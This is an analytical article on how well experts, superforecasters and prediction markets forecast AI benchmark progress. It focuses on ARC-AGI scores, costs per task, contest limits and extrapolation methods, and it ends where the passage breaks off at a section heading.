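The institute's expert panel gave much lower forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a growing collection of programming-contest problems. When the paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model solved none of the hard problems. In forecasts made between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on those problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

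GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the result came after the survey closed, although OpenAI had released the model nine days before the deadline. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. However, a quarter of the superforecasters on the panel expected at least 60% by 2030.

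The problems change each quarter, and the institute acknowledges that scores on later sets may be lower, but it says the 2026 question will still settle at 33% or above. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. On such a small test, five successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was too low under the question's rules, but the result is weaker evidence that experts misjudged the underlying ability.

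### Forecast dates on ARC-AGI

Few people forecast when AI systems would reach a given score on ARC-AGI, and their forecasts were mostly too late. In July 2024, Metaculus opened *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) on the original ARC tasks. Its four forecasters had a median of July 2026, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from June 2025 to March 2028. The question resolved on December 20, 2024, after the o3 preview's result, about a year and a half before the median. A similar Metaculus question with the same threshold, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, was still open in February 2025, with six forecasters and a median of February 2026, so the o3 result evidently counted for the first question but not the second.

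The clearest example of a prediction market for ARC-AGI-3 is Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, which uses the verified leaderboard. Traders buy and sell shares in a series of deadlines, and the prices together give a distribution of dates. In mid-June 2026, the prices implied a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% before July, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. If the probability is spread evenly between deadlines, the median date is December 22, 2026. Astra's verified score of 62.7% came on September 3, about three and a half months before that median.

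The near-term price was far too high. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the best score before that model was 1.5%, so reaching 50% by July would have required a very large jump in two weeks. If we leave out that 15% and rescale the rest, the median moves to early February 2027. Only 26 people had traded in this market, for a total of about 1,500 mana. Manifold offers each new user 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could have moved the prices a long way.

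Traders on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first* gave OpenAI a 32% chance of being first to reach a score of 50%, narrowly ahead of Anthropic at 26% and Google at 23%. OpenAI did so with Astra, but this is weak evidence that the market forecasts well, because it had only 22 traders and its favourite was at only 32%.

Another market, Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, had 75 traders and a price of 16% at the start of May. One trader thought the true chance was below 1%. The deadline is December 31, 2026. Astra has scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, both below the human baseline of 100%.

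Traders can also be right for bad reasons. On March 24, 2026, the price on Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90%* implied an 18% chance that a model would pass that mark on ARC-AGI-2 before April. Early that month, an account marked as a bot had bet that none would, claiming that the best single models were scoring between 30% and 50%, although Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% in February. The bot's bet was still correct, because no model had a verified score of even 85% until late April.

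Other forecasts for 2026 have had mixed results so far. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but the evidence was more ambiguous on a closer look.

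Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from more than 100 subjects. The top score was 38.3% on February 2, but the question doesn't resolve until December 18.

### Scores under a contest limit

Forecasts for the 2025 ARC Prize contest did well. The contest's \$50 computing budget and ban on internet access kept commercial models out. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025), the final crowd forecast gave a 54% chance that the winner would score at least 20% but less than 30% on ARC-AGI-2. It gave 15% to lower scores and most of the rest to the 30–45% bracket. ARC Prize reports that 1,455 teams entered and the winner scored 24%.

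That forecast came from only 17 people, compared with an average of 154 on the site's older questions. They could see the public standings and revise their forecast until the contest ended. But Chollet and colleagues explain that the standings were based on the semi-private tasks, while the prizes depended on the private ones, so forecasters had to allow for the difference. The team leading the standings reached 27.08%, but a different team won.

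In the other forecast, Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 people predicted what the top score in the standings would be on August 31, 2025. When the question closed on August 1, the median was 23.95%, the middle half ran from 21.96% to 26.68%, and the estimated chance of a score above 30% was 8.7%.

AI CERTs, a certification company, says that the Swiss company Giotto.ai announced a score of 22.36% in August and that Reuters reported about 25% in September. Assuming no other team was ahead, the top score on August 31 was probably between those two figures. Any score in that range would be within two points of the forecast's median and inside its middle half.

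A third forecast is harder to interpret. In Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, 78 people traded on whether the contest winner would reach 50%, and the market settled as "no" on December 5. On November 24, three weeks after entries closed, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* listed a 19% chance of a top score of at least 50%. If traders were forecasting the contest result, 19% was much too high. But the listing didn't mention the prize, so some traders may have had commercial models in mind, and one of those, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 50% in December.

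### Whether the errors have a direction

Forecasters have usually underestimated progress when there was no resource limit. By a rough count, 15 of 18 central forecasts were too low or too late, though two of those 15 (RE-Bench and FrontierMath) were almost exactly right. The 18 comprise Hypermind's four for 2022, Steinhardt's two for 2023, four from the institute's tournament, five from the AI Digest survey, one from the expert panel, and the Metaculus and Manifold dates for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3.

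These 18 tests aren't independent, because MATH and MMLU each appear three times and one new method can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. Surprising results may also get more attention than accurate forecasts. The pattern is a reason to give fast progress more probability, but not to add a fixed number of points to every forecast. Adding 10 points to the AI Digest medians, for example, would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

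There is much less evidence on fixed limits. Both accurate forecasts concern the same contest in the same year, so they are closer to one case than two. Their lead times were also much shorter. Metaculus closed its question a month before the settlement date, and Good Judgment Open's crowd could update until the last day, whereas most of the forecasts without a limit were made a year or more ahead. The FrontierMath forecast shows that people can sometimes be accurate a year ahead without a limit.

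There is still good reason to expect a limit to help. The best commercial score on ARC-AGI-2 nearly tripled between October and December 2025, but people forecasting the contest didn't have to predict that increase.

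## How far a cost limit delayed high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A cost limit may make scores easier to forecast, but it can also delay high scores. ARC Prize has published costs alongside many of the scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so the delay can be estimated. On ARC-AGI-1, the first score above 85% cost thousands of dollars a task. Reaching that level for \$12 a task took another year, and reaching it for about 50 cents took two months more. On ARC-AGI-2, the first verified score of 85% cost less than \$2 a task, so a \$2 limit caused no delay in the official record.

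### The o3 preview

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Programs that tried huge numbers of candidate rules had reached up to 50%, but someone following only language models would have seen no score above 5% in those four years.

On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two compute settings. The model made six attempts at each task in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the expensive one.

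| Attempts per task | Score on 100 semi-private tasks | Score on 400 public tasks | Tokens per semi-private task | Estimated cost per semi-private task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 335,000 | \$27 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 57 million | \$4,560 |

ARC Prize puts the difference in compute at a factor of 172. Almost all of it came from extra attempts, since each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings. Many of the attempts must have run in parallel, because the time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes. ARC Prize speculated that the model searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by some kind of evaluator.

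The extra spending raised the score on the semi-private tasks by 11.8 percentage points, or 0.36 on the logit scale for each tenfold increase in cost. Linear interpolation between the two results on that scale gives a cost of about \$1,200 a task for an 85% score, so the \$4,560 run cost more than was needed to reach that threshold.

OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training tasks. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much of the score depended on it.

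The costs are estimates because OpenAI never sold the preview. In March 2025, ARC Prize priced the preview's tokens at the rate for o1-pro, an earlier OpenAI model, and in December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of \$80 per million tokens. The newer price gives the \$4,560 in the table and the figure of about \$4,500 in ARC Prize's December comparison. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives \$200 a task for the cheaper setting, which probably reflects the older price. On that basis, the expensive setting would have cost about \$34,000 a task.

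Whether the cheaper result was eligible for the leaderboard, which had a limit of \$10,000 per run, also depends on which price is used. At \$27 a task, the 100 semi-private tasks cost about \$2,700, but at \$200 they would have cost \$20,000. ARC Prize's revised figure of \$167 a task for the cheaper setting on the public set looks wrong, because the token count it reports there implies about \$22.

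Even \$27 was expensive compared with the roughly \$5 a task that ARC Prize had paid people. ARC Prize expected models to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline". This was right, as a year later a model scored almost 85% for 17 cents a task.

### Reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-1 for less

The table shows the earliest result at or near 85% in each cost band, counting only results with a known or estimated cost. Two bands have a second entry because the first result's cost is uncertain or its score is just under 85%. All scores are for the semi-private tasks.

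| Cost band | System | Date | Score | Cost per task | Months after o3 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over \$1,000 | o3 preview | December 20, 2024 | 87.5% | \$4,560 | 0 |
| \$10 to \$100 | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | November 18, 2025 | 87.5% | \$44.26 (presumed) | 11 |
| \$10 to \$100 | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 90.5% | \$11.64 | 12 |
| \$0.10 to \$1 | Gemini 3 Flash | December 17, 2025 | 84.7% | \$0.17 | 12 |
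| \$0.10 to \$1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | \$0.52 | 14 |
| Under \$0.10 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 31, 2026 | 89.0% | \$0.02 | 19 |

The Deep Think figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*, which calls the cost unknown but presumes it was \$44.26. The last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

The cost fell by a factor of about 100, from \$4,560 to \$44.26, in 11 months. It fell by a further factor of 260, to 17 cents, in one month, if we accept a score 0.3 points below the threshold. So tightening the cost limit tenfold doesn't add a fixed delay. Most of the wait was for better models, which then arrived at several prices within a few weeks.

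Each of o3's attempts cost about \$4.45, so \$11.64 would have paid for fewer than three. GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher for that amount than o3 did with 1,024 attempts. The 390-fold fall in cost came mainly from better models no longer needing hundreds of attempts.

DeepSeek's model scored 84.0% at its low reasoning setting, 87.0% at high and 89.0% at max, according to ARC Prize. The max setting cost 2 cents a task, so all three settings were well below the contest's budget of about 42 cents a task.

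### Testing the date-at-a-budget formula

The formula for the date at a budget gives a wait of ln(C ÷ c) ÷ ln(g) years, where C is the starting cost, c is the budget and g is the factor by which costs fall each year. Suppose a forecaster had applied it on December 11, 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for \$11.64. To meet the contest's budget of \$0.42, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 27.7, whose natural logarithm is 3.32.

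| Annual fall in cost (g) | Wait | Forecast date for \$0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 25 months | January 2028 |
| 10 times | 17 months | May 2027 |
| 50 times | 10 months | October 2026 |
| 390 times | 7 months | July 2026 |

Gemini 3 Flash came out six days after the starting date and scored 84.7% for 17 cents. If that score is close enough to 85%, every forecast in the table was at least six months too late.

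A strict 85% threshold makes the comparison less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it by 13 points in February 2026, but at 52 cents a task it was slightly over budget. DeepSeek met both conditions on July 31, four weeks after the earliest forecast and well before the other three. It may not have been the first model able to meet both, because Gemini 3.1 Pro could probably have passed 85% with less reasoning.

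Raising the budget to \$0.52 gives a cleaner test of the formula. Even if costs fall 390-fold a year, it then forecasts June 2026, four months after Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%. If they fall 10-fold a year, it forecasts April 2027.

Part of the error came from the starting cost. The formula should start from the lowest cost of reaching 85%, but \$11.64 was the cost of a record score from one of the most expensive models on sale. The same day, OpenAI reported 86.2% for the ordinary GPT-5.2, according to a table in The Decoder. At its highest reasoning setting, that model cost \$1.90 a task on the harder ARC-AGI-2, so it probably cost no more on ARC-AGI-1. Starting from \$1.90, the cost is forecast to reach 42 cents in November 2026 if it falls by a factor of 5 a year, or in August 2026 if it falls by a factor of 10. Those dates are much earlier, but still months after Gemini 3 Flash.

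The cheapest way to reach a score also switches from one model to another, but the formula wrongly treats it as a single product whose price falls smoothly. Between December 11 and December 17, GPT-5.2 Pro got no cheaper, but Google released a small model that could do nearly as well on these puzzles. If a small model has learned most of what a large one has about a type of task, its release can cut the cost by a factor of 50 or more in a day.

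Converting such a switch into an annual rate gives absurd results. The cost fell from \$11.64 to \$0.52 in about ten weeks, which is equivalent to falling by a factor of roughly ten million in a year. A forecaster using any reasonable value of g would not have predicted that drop, and one who set g to match it afterwards would expect the next drop far too soon.

The formula looks better at a lower threshold and over a longer period. The o3 preview scored 75.7% for \$27 in December 2024. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*. The cost of nearly the same score therefore fell at an annual rate of about 80 times. By July 2026, DeepSeek's model was scoring well above 75% for 2 cents, so the cost had fallen further, at an annual rate of at least about 100 times.

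Those rates are much faster than the factor of 5 to 13 a year that seemed most reasonable across benchmarks, but close to the factor of 75 a year that Roodman and Bye found for scores models had only just reached. They also depend on o3's price, which is uncertain. If the preview's cheaper setting cost \$200 a task, the first fall was by a factor of about 700 a year.

### Lower costs on ARC-AGI-2

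ARC Prize (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 for \$0.81 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for \$2.20. Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54%, but the cost rose to \$31 a task. Poetiq reported similar accuracy when it used the software with Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost.

A few days later, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% without any such software for \$1.90 a task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. That was almost the same score as Poetiq's for a sixteenth of the cost. The post also says GPT-5.2 was cheaper than the human testers, who received \$5 a task and a show-up fee of \$115 to \$150. However, whether the model was cheaper than a person depends on the wage. At the average of about 300 seconds a task, \$5 a task amounts to \$60 an hour, and someone paid \$15 an hour would cost \$1.25 a task.

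No system had yet come close to 85%. The next table shows the main steps towards that score and, for comparison, DeepSeek's much cheaper result.

| Cost band | System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 to \$100 | Johan Land's custom system | January 2026 | 72.9% | \$38.99 |
| \$10 to \$100 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 12, 2026 | 84.6% | About \$13 |
| \$1 to \$10 | GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 85.0% | \$1.87 (reported) |
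| Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 92.5% | Not listed |
| Under \$0.10 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 31, 2026 | 61.4% | \$0.04 |

The cost fell at each step as the score rose towards 85%. GPT-5.5 was the first model with a verified 85%, and it was cheaper than the two systems above it, so a limit of \$2 would not have delayed the date on which the threshold was passed. If Deep Think's 84.6% counts as a success, the delay is 70 days.

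The true delay was probably longer, because nobody submitted an ARC-AGI-2 run like o3's with 1,024 attempts. Poetiq's software multiplied the cost of Gemini 3 Pro by 38 and raised the logit of its score by 0.96. If extra spending had raised GPT-5.2's score in the same way, it could have reached 85% in December 2025 for about \$900 a task, more than four months before GPT-5.5 did. Running 120 tasks would then have cost over \$100,000, ten times the leaderboard's limit.

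That estimate may be much too high. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq's software raised GPT-5.2's score to 75% on the public tasks for less than \$8 a task. The software had GPT-5.2 write code for each puzzle, ran and corrected the code, and combined the results of several independent attempts. If that score carried over to the semi-private tasks, reaching 85% might have cost far less than \$900.

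The date when a model first reached 85% for under \$1 is less clear. ARC Prize's table of results lists 89.2% on September 2, 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, but doesn't give costs for it or for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says only that the model's 90.4% came at a "slightly higher cost" than earlier leading results.

Extra reasoning still helps on ARC-AGI-2 after it has stopped helping on ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both its high and max settings, but its ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 88.3% at high to 90.4% at max. DeepSeek's July model gained far more on ARC-AGI-2, rising from 46.0% at low to 61.4% at max. A tight budget therefore lowers a cheaper model's ARC-AGI-2 score by many more points.

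The 50% threshold on ARC-AGI-2 provides a second test of the formula. GPT-5.2 passed it for \$1.90 on December 11, 2025, and DeepSeek passed it for 4 cents on July 31, 2026. Starting from the GPT-5.2 result, the formula would have predicted a cost of 4 cents by August 2027 if costs fell by a factor of 10 a year, and by December 2026 if they fell by a factor of 50. With a factor of 390, the predicted date was August 4, 2026, four days late. But the 390 came from the unusually expensive o3 run, so the close match is mostly a coincidence.

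DeepSeek's cheap models have continued to improve. ARC Prize reports 72.9% for V4.1 Flash on September 10 and 78.1% for a revised version on October 17. A straight line on the logit scale through the July and October scores reaches 85% at the beginning of December 2026. A line through the September and October scores reaches it in the middle of that month. If the newer versions cost about as much as the July one, a score of 85% for a few cents would come less than eight months after GPT-5.5 first reached it for \$1.87.

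### Why contest scores are lower

No winner of the prize competition has come close to 85% on the private tasks. The ARChitects won in 2024 with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and no single entry did much better. However, ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of inexpensive entries could reach 81%. Running that many entries could easily exceed the budget for one, but the result suggests that inexpensive methods, taken together, already solved most of the tasks.

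The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.0% for 20 cents a task, less than half the budget. ARC Prize lists 16.5% for second place and 12.6% for third, while fourth and fifth both scored below 7%. Without NVARC, the top score would have been below the 20–30% bracket that forecasters on Good Judgment Open thought most likely, so the result was more fragile than the small error in their forecast suggests.

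NVARC combined a model that continued training on each new puzzle's examples with a very small network that repeatedly revised its answers. The ARChitects, who placed second, used a language model adapted to two-dimensional grids that also revised its answers in several rounds. Both approaches used their computing only for this type of puzzle, whereas a commercial model has to handle almost any request.

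The budget alone can't explain the gap between contest entries and commercial models. In July 2026, DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% for 4 cents a task, a fifth of what NVARC had spent per task to score 24% the previous November. Eight more months of progress explain some of the difference, and the two were tested on different hidden tasks. But contest entrants also had to meet conditions unrelated to price.

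Entries run offline, so they can't send puzzles to GPT or Claude. In 2026, ARC Prize requires entrants seeking a prize to release their own code and methods under a very permissive licence before they receive their official private scores. Any outside code they use must also allow public sharing. A company could therefore meet the cost limit with a cheap commercial model and still be unable or unwilling to enter that model.

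DeepSeek's model can be downloaded, so the ban on internet access doesn't by itself exclude it, but it would still have to fit on the contest's hardware and finish in time. The 4-cent figure is its cost on servers built to run large models efficiently for many customers. Four cents' worth of time on a single contest machine might not be enough to run it at all.

In its 2025 review, ARC Prize argued that engineering was now the main obstacle to 85% accuracy, while efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. The claim about accuracy looks right, since commercial models passed 85% within five months. The claim about efficiency looks too pessimistic for commercial models, whose costs also fell quickly, though it may still hold for contest entries.

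Scores under contest conditions have risen somewhat since then. AlexNot, a special-purpose solver, reportedly scored 13.33% (16 of 120) on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Combined with NVARC's system, it reportedly reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The comparable 2025 figure is the 27.08% that led the standings, because NVARC's winning 24% was on the private tasks.

Entries for the 2026 contest closed on November 2, and ARC Prize has scheduled the results for December 4. A winning score of 85% would show that a system can reach that level while meeting both the budget and the other rules. If the top score is much lower, 85% might still be possible at 42 cents a task, because the rules exclude most commercial models whatever they cost.

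### Cheap solvers built for the puzzles

Some researchers have tackled the cost problem by building tiny models that can only solve ARC puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while large language models have billions or more. The small model solved about 76% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, with two attempts at each.

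Cognizant originally wanted to train a program to judge how close a proposed grid was to the right answer, and use it to guide a search. That worked less well than hoped, but the model built to generate proposals turned out to be a good solver. Cognizant improved it by preserving the grid's two-dimensional layout, training on altered copies of the examples, and having it predict several tokens at once.

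Training the model from scratch and generating all its answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. At a rental price of \$2.50 an hour, this costs about \$10, or less than 3 cents a task. A faster configuration scored about 44% in 17 minutes. An ensemble of eight models reached about 80%. It would cost roughly 20 cents a task if each of the eight took as long as the single model.

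Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a run on the public tasks that took an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card and cost 67 cents in total, or less than a fifth of a cent per task. Vakde trained a small model from scratch on the training puzzles and on the example grids of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle had its own set of learned numbers, which let the model share what it learned across puzzles while keeping their rules separate.

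| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant, one model | About 76% | About 17% | About \$10 for the ARC-AGI-1 run |
| Cognizant, eight models | About 80% | About 22% | Perhaps \$80 for the ARC-AGI-1 run |
| Vakde | 44% | 7% | \$0.67 for the ARC-AGI-1 run |
| Tiny Recursive Model | About 45% | About 8% | 7 million parameters |
| CompressARC | 20–34% | About 4% | About 20 minutes per task on one consumer card |

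The last two, the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC, were prize-winning papers in the 2025 contest. The Tiny Recursive Model improves its answer over up to 16 steps. ARC Prize describes CompressARC as having only 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. CompressARC is slow despite its small size because it trains a new network for each task. At 20 minutes a task, 400 tasks would take more than five days on one GPU.

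These systems would probably score lower on hidden tasks than on public ones. The o3 preview scored 4 to 7 points higher on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones. A similar gap would put Cognizant's single model at around 70% on hidden tasks. The gap could be larger if researchers chose their designs by checking results on the public set.

The costs aren't quite comparable with those of commercial models either. Cognizant's and Vakde's costs include all the training of the final model, but not the failed experiments and researchers' time that led to its design. A commercial model's cost per task leaves out most of what the company spent to create the model.

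For someone who only wants a high score at a low running cost, these solvers have already lost much of their advantage. In July 2026, DeepSeek's general-purpose model scored 89.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at 2 cents per task. Cognizant announced its 76% on the easier public tasks in September, at a probably similar cost. Vakde's system was still about ten times cheaper than DeepSeek's, but it solved about half as many tasks.

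All these solvers did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's score fell from about 76% to 17%, and even its eight-model ensemble solved only about 22% of tasks. A method that makes simple grid puzzles very cheap to solve may therefore help solvers reach 85% sooner on ARC-AGI-1 but not much sooner on ARC-AGI-2, even though the grids look the same.

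## Whether the rise on ARC-AGI-3 could have been forecast

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% or 99.9% on September 3, depending on the harness. Extrapolating from past scores in early June would have led to a forecast of reaching 85% in 2027. The forecast would have moved to December 2026 if made on July 9, and to October if made on July 24. Extrapolation therefore didn't give a reasonably good forecast until about six weeks before Astra.

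### From half a percent to saturation

The table shows the record scores on the semi-private games and two later results. The costs are for a whole run of 55 games.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not listed |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Just over \$10,000 |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Nearly \$20,000 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not listed |
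| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | \$26,098 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | \$18,817 |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not listed |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not listed |

ARC Prize also lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. At least five models now score within three points of each other at the top of the scale, so the benchmark is close to saturated even in the strict sense, less than eight months after its release.

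The March score was too low to be very informative. In a game with six levels, the first level counts for about 5% of that game's score. If all 55 games had six levels, a system could score 0.5% overall by finishing the first level of six games at human pace and failing everything else. The designers deliberately made first levels easy, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper accepts that random play will sometimes complete them.

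The March scores also changed after publication. The Decoder first reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. After the April change to the scoring rule, the paper listed Opus 4.6 at 0.50% and Gemini at 0.40%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rule's easier human baseline should only raise scores, so the rule probably wasn't the only difference.

These small revisions would have mattered to a forecaster in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's 0.43% beat the original record of 0.37%, and a line through those two scores on the logit scale reaches 85% in early 2030. But it was below the corrected record of 0.50%, so the frontier was flat and a line through it never reaches 85%.

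Adding results from before the release makes the trend look worse. In August 2025, a team from Tufa Labs won a preview contest with a score of 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. That contest had only three hidden games. A forecaster who put that score on the same chart would have seen the best score fall to 0.5% over the next seven months.

### Replaying the forecast

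The next table shows what a forecaster would have predicted after each new record by drawing a straight line on the logit scale from the March score to the latest one. The dates assume that the March score counts from the benchmark's release on March 25.

| Date of forecast | Latest record | Predicted date for 85% | Predicted score on September 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 1.5% | End of May 2027 | 7% |
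| July 9 | 7.8% | Mid-December 2026 | 27% |
| July 24 | 30.16% | Early October 2026 | 66% |

If the Provider Adapter score counts, models reached 85% on September 3. In that case, the June forecast put the date almost nine months too late, the first July forecast more than three months too late, and the second about four weeks too late.

On the Standard harness, the July 24 forecast for September 3 was three points too high. A line from March to Astra's 62.7% reaches 85% on October 7, so Astra's result hardly changed the forecast date. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% on October 13, but it may not have used the Standard harness, because ARC Prize's leaderboard accepts scores from either one. If it did, the July 24 forecast for reaching 85% was less than two weeks too early. If it didn't, it isn't clear whether or when a model has reached 85% on the Standard harness.

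The close match on September 3 was partly luck. A least-squares line fitted to all four records on July 24 would have given 45% for that date instead of 66%. A Gompertz curve through the March and July 24 scores gives 48%, and a line through only the two July scores gives 97%. Using every record gave a worse forecast than using two on ARC-AGI-3, although it gave a better one on ARC-AGI-2.

Alberto, who writes about AI in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, made a similar forecast in July. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, he wrote, half joking, that extending the line "the way the AI guys like to do" meant saturation by the end of the year. The calculation gives the same result, and the models saturated the benchmark before then.

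Alberto also mentioned that ARC Prize had not yet tested Anthropic's Fable. ARC Prize later told The Decoder that models of that class score around 20% (*Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). If a forecaster had known this on July 9, the line would have reached 85% in early October instead of mid-December. Part of the apparent jump between July 9 and July 24 therefore came from the order in which ARC Prize tested the models.

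In June, people on Manifold did slightly better than the line. The June 1 line reaches 50% in mid-February 2027, while the median date on Manifold was late December 2026, or early February 2027 without the implausible bets on a quick success.

### How the scoring rule steepens the curve

Because the action ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes four times the baseline scores 6%. To pass 85%, a system can take at most about 8% more actions than the baseline.

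Suppose a system finishes every level and halves its number of actions every two months. Its score rises from 6% to 25% in the first two months. A logit line through those two scores reaches 85% three and a half months later, but the system gets there in less than two. The logit forecast is too late because the score under this rule doesn't level off as it approaches 100%. On puzzles that need a long series of correct steps, the same kind of forecast can be much too early.

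Finishing more levels steepens the curve further. In a six-level game, the first three levels carry only 29% of the weight, so a system that finishes just those, with twice the human number of actions, scores 7%. If it then learns to finish all six with the human number of actions, it scores 100%. Its score rises 14-fold when it doubles the number of levels it finishes and halves its actions per level.

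The five-times limit on actions hides progress at the bottom of the scale. A system that improves from 20 times the human action count to six times still scores zero on the level. If it improves a little more, to just under five times, it scores 4% and reaches the next level, which is worth more.

### Signs of progress outside the official scores

ARC Prize publishes recordings of each model's games, and these showed progress that barely appeared in the scores. In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models usually identified what an action did but couldn't work out the rule behind it. They also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Breakout or other familiar games. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept that theory and got stuck on the second level.

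By June, this had begun to change. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 worked out a mirror rule in the game ar25 by the fifth frame and finished the first level in 24 actions. Opus 4.7 had needed 136 and never stated the rule. Under the squared ratio, and ignoring the caps, Opus 4.8 scored 32 times as high on that level. But first levels carry little weight in the overall score, which was still only 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

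Readers disagreed about what that score meant. One replied that the benchmark was practically at 0% until some system reached 10%. Another called the acceleration "insane" and suggested that ARC Prize start work on a fourth version. The second reader was closer to the truth, but the first had a point about the statistics, because one fully solved game out of 55 is worth 1.8%, more than Opus 4.8's entire score.

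Results from models run with harnesses were a stronger clue, and they were available from the start. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python code to search its own history of moves and frames. On a version of the public game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0.0% without it. Symbolica, an AI company, built a different system in which one model delegated work to others and received short summaries. Both systems solved all three of the public games they had been built around.

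The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this mainly as a warning about harnesses, because Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on the game bp35 with or without Duke's software. But it was also evidence that a current model could read the screen and plan well enough to win at least some games if it could remember what had happened. That would have justified giving more probability to a quick rise, but not predicting a particular date.

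Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were much less helpful, and a forecast that converted them into ARC-AGI-3 scores would have been badly wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, while Opus 4.8 scored about 72% and 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 but scored about a quarter as much on ARC-AGI-3. Some smaller models still have this gap. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

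### Changes to the official test

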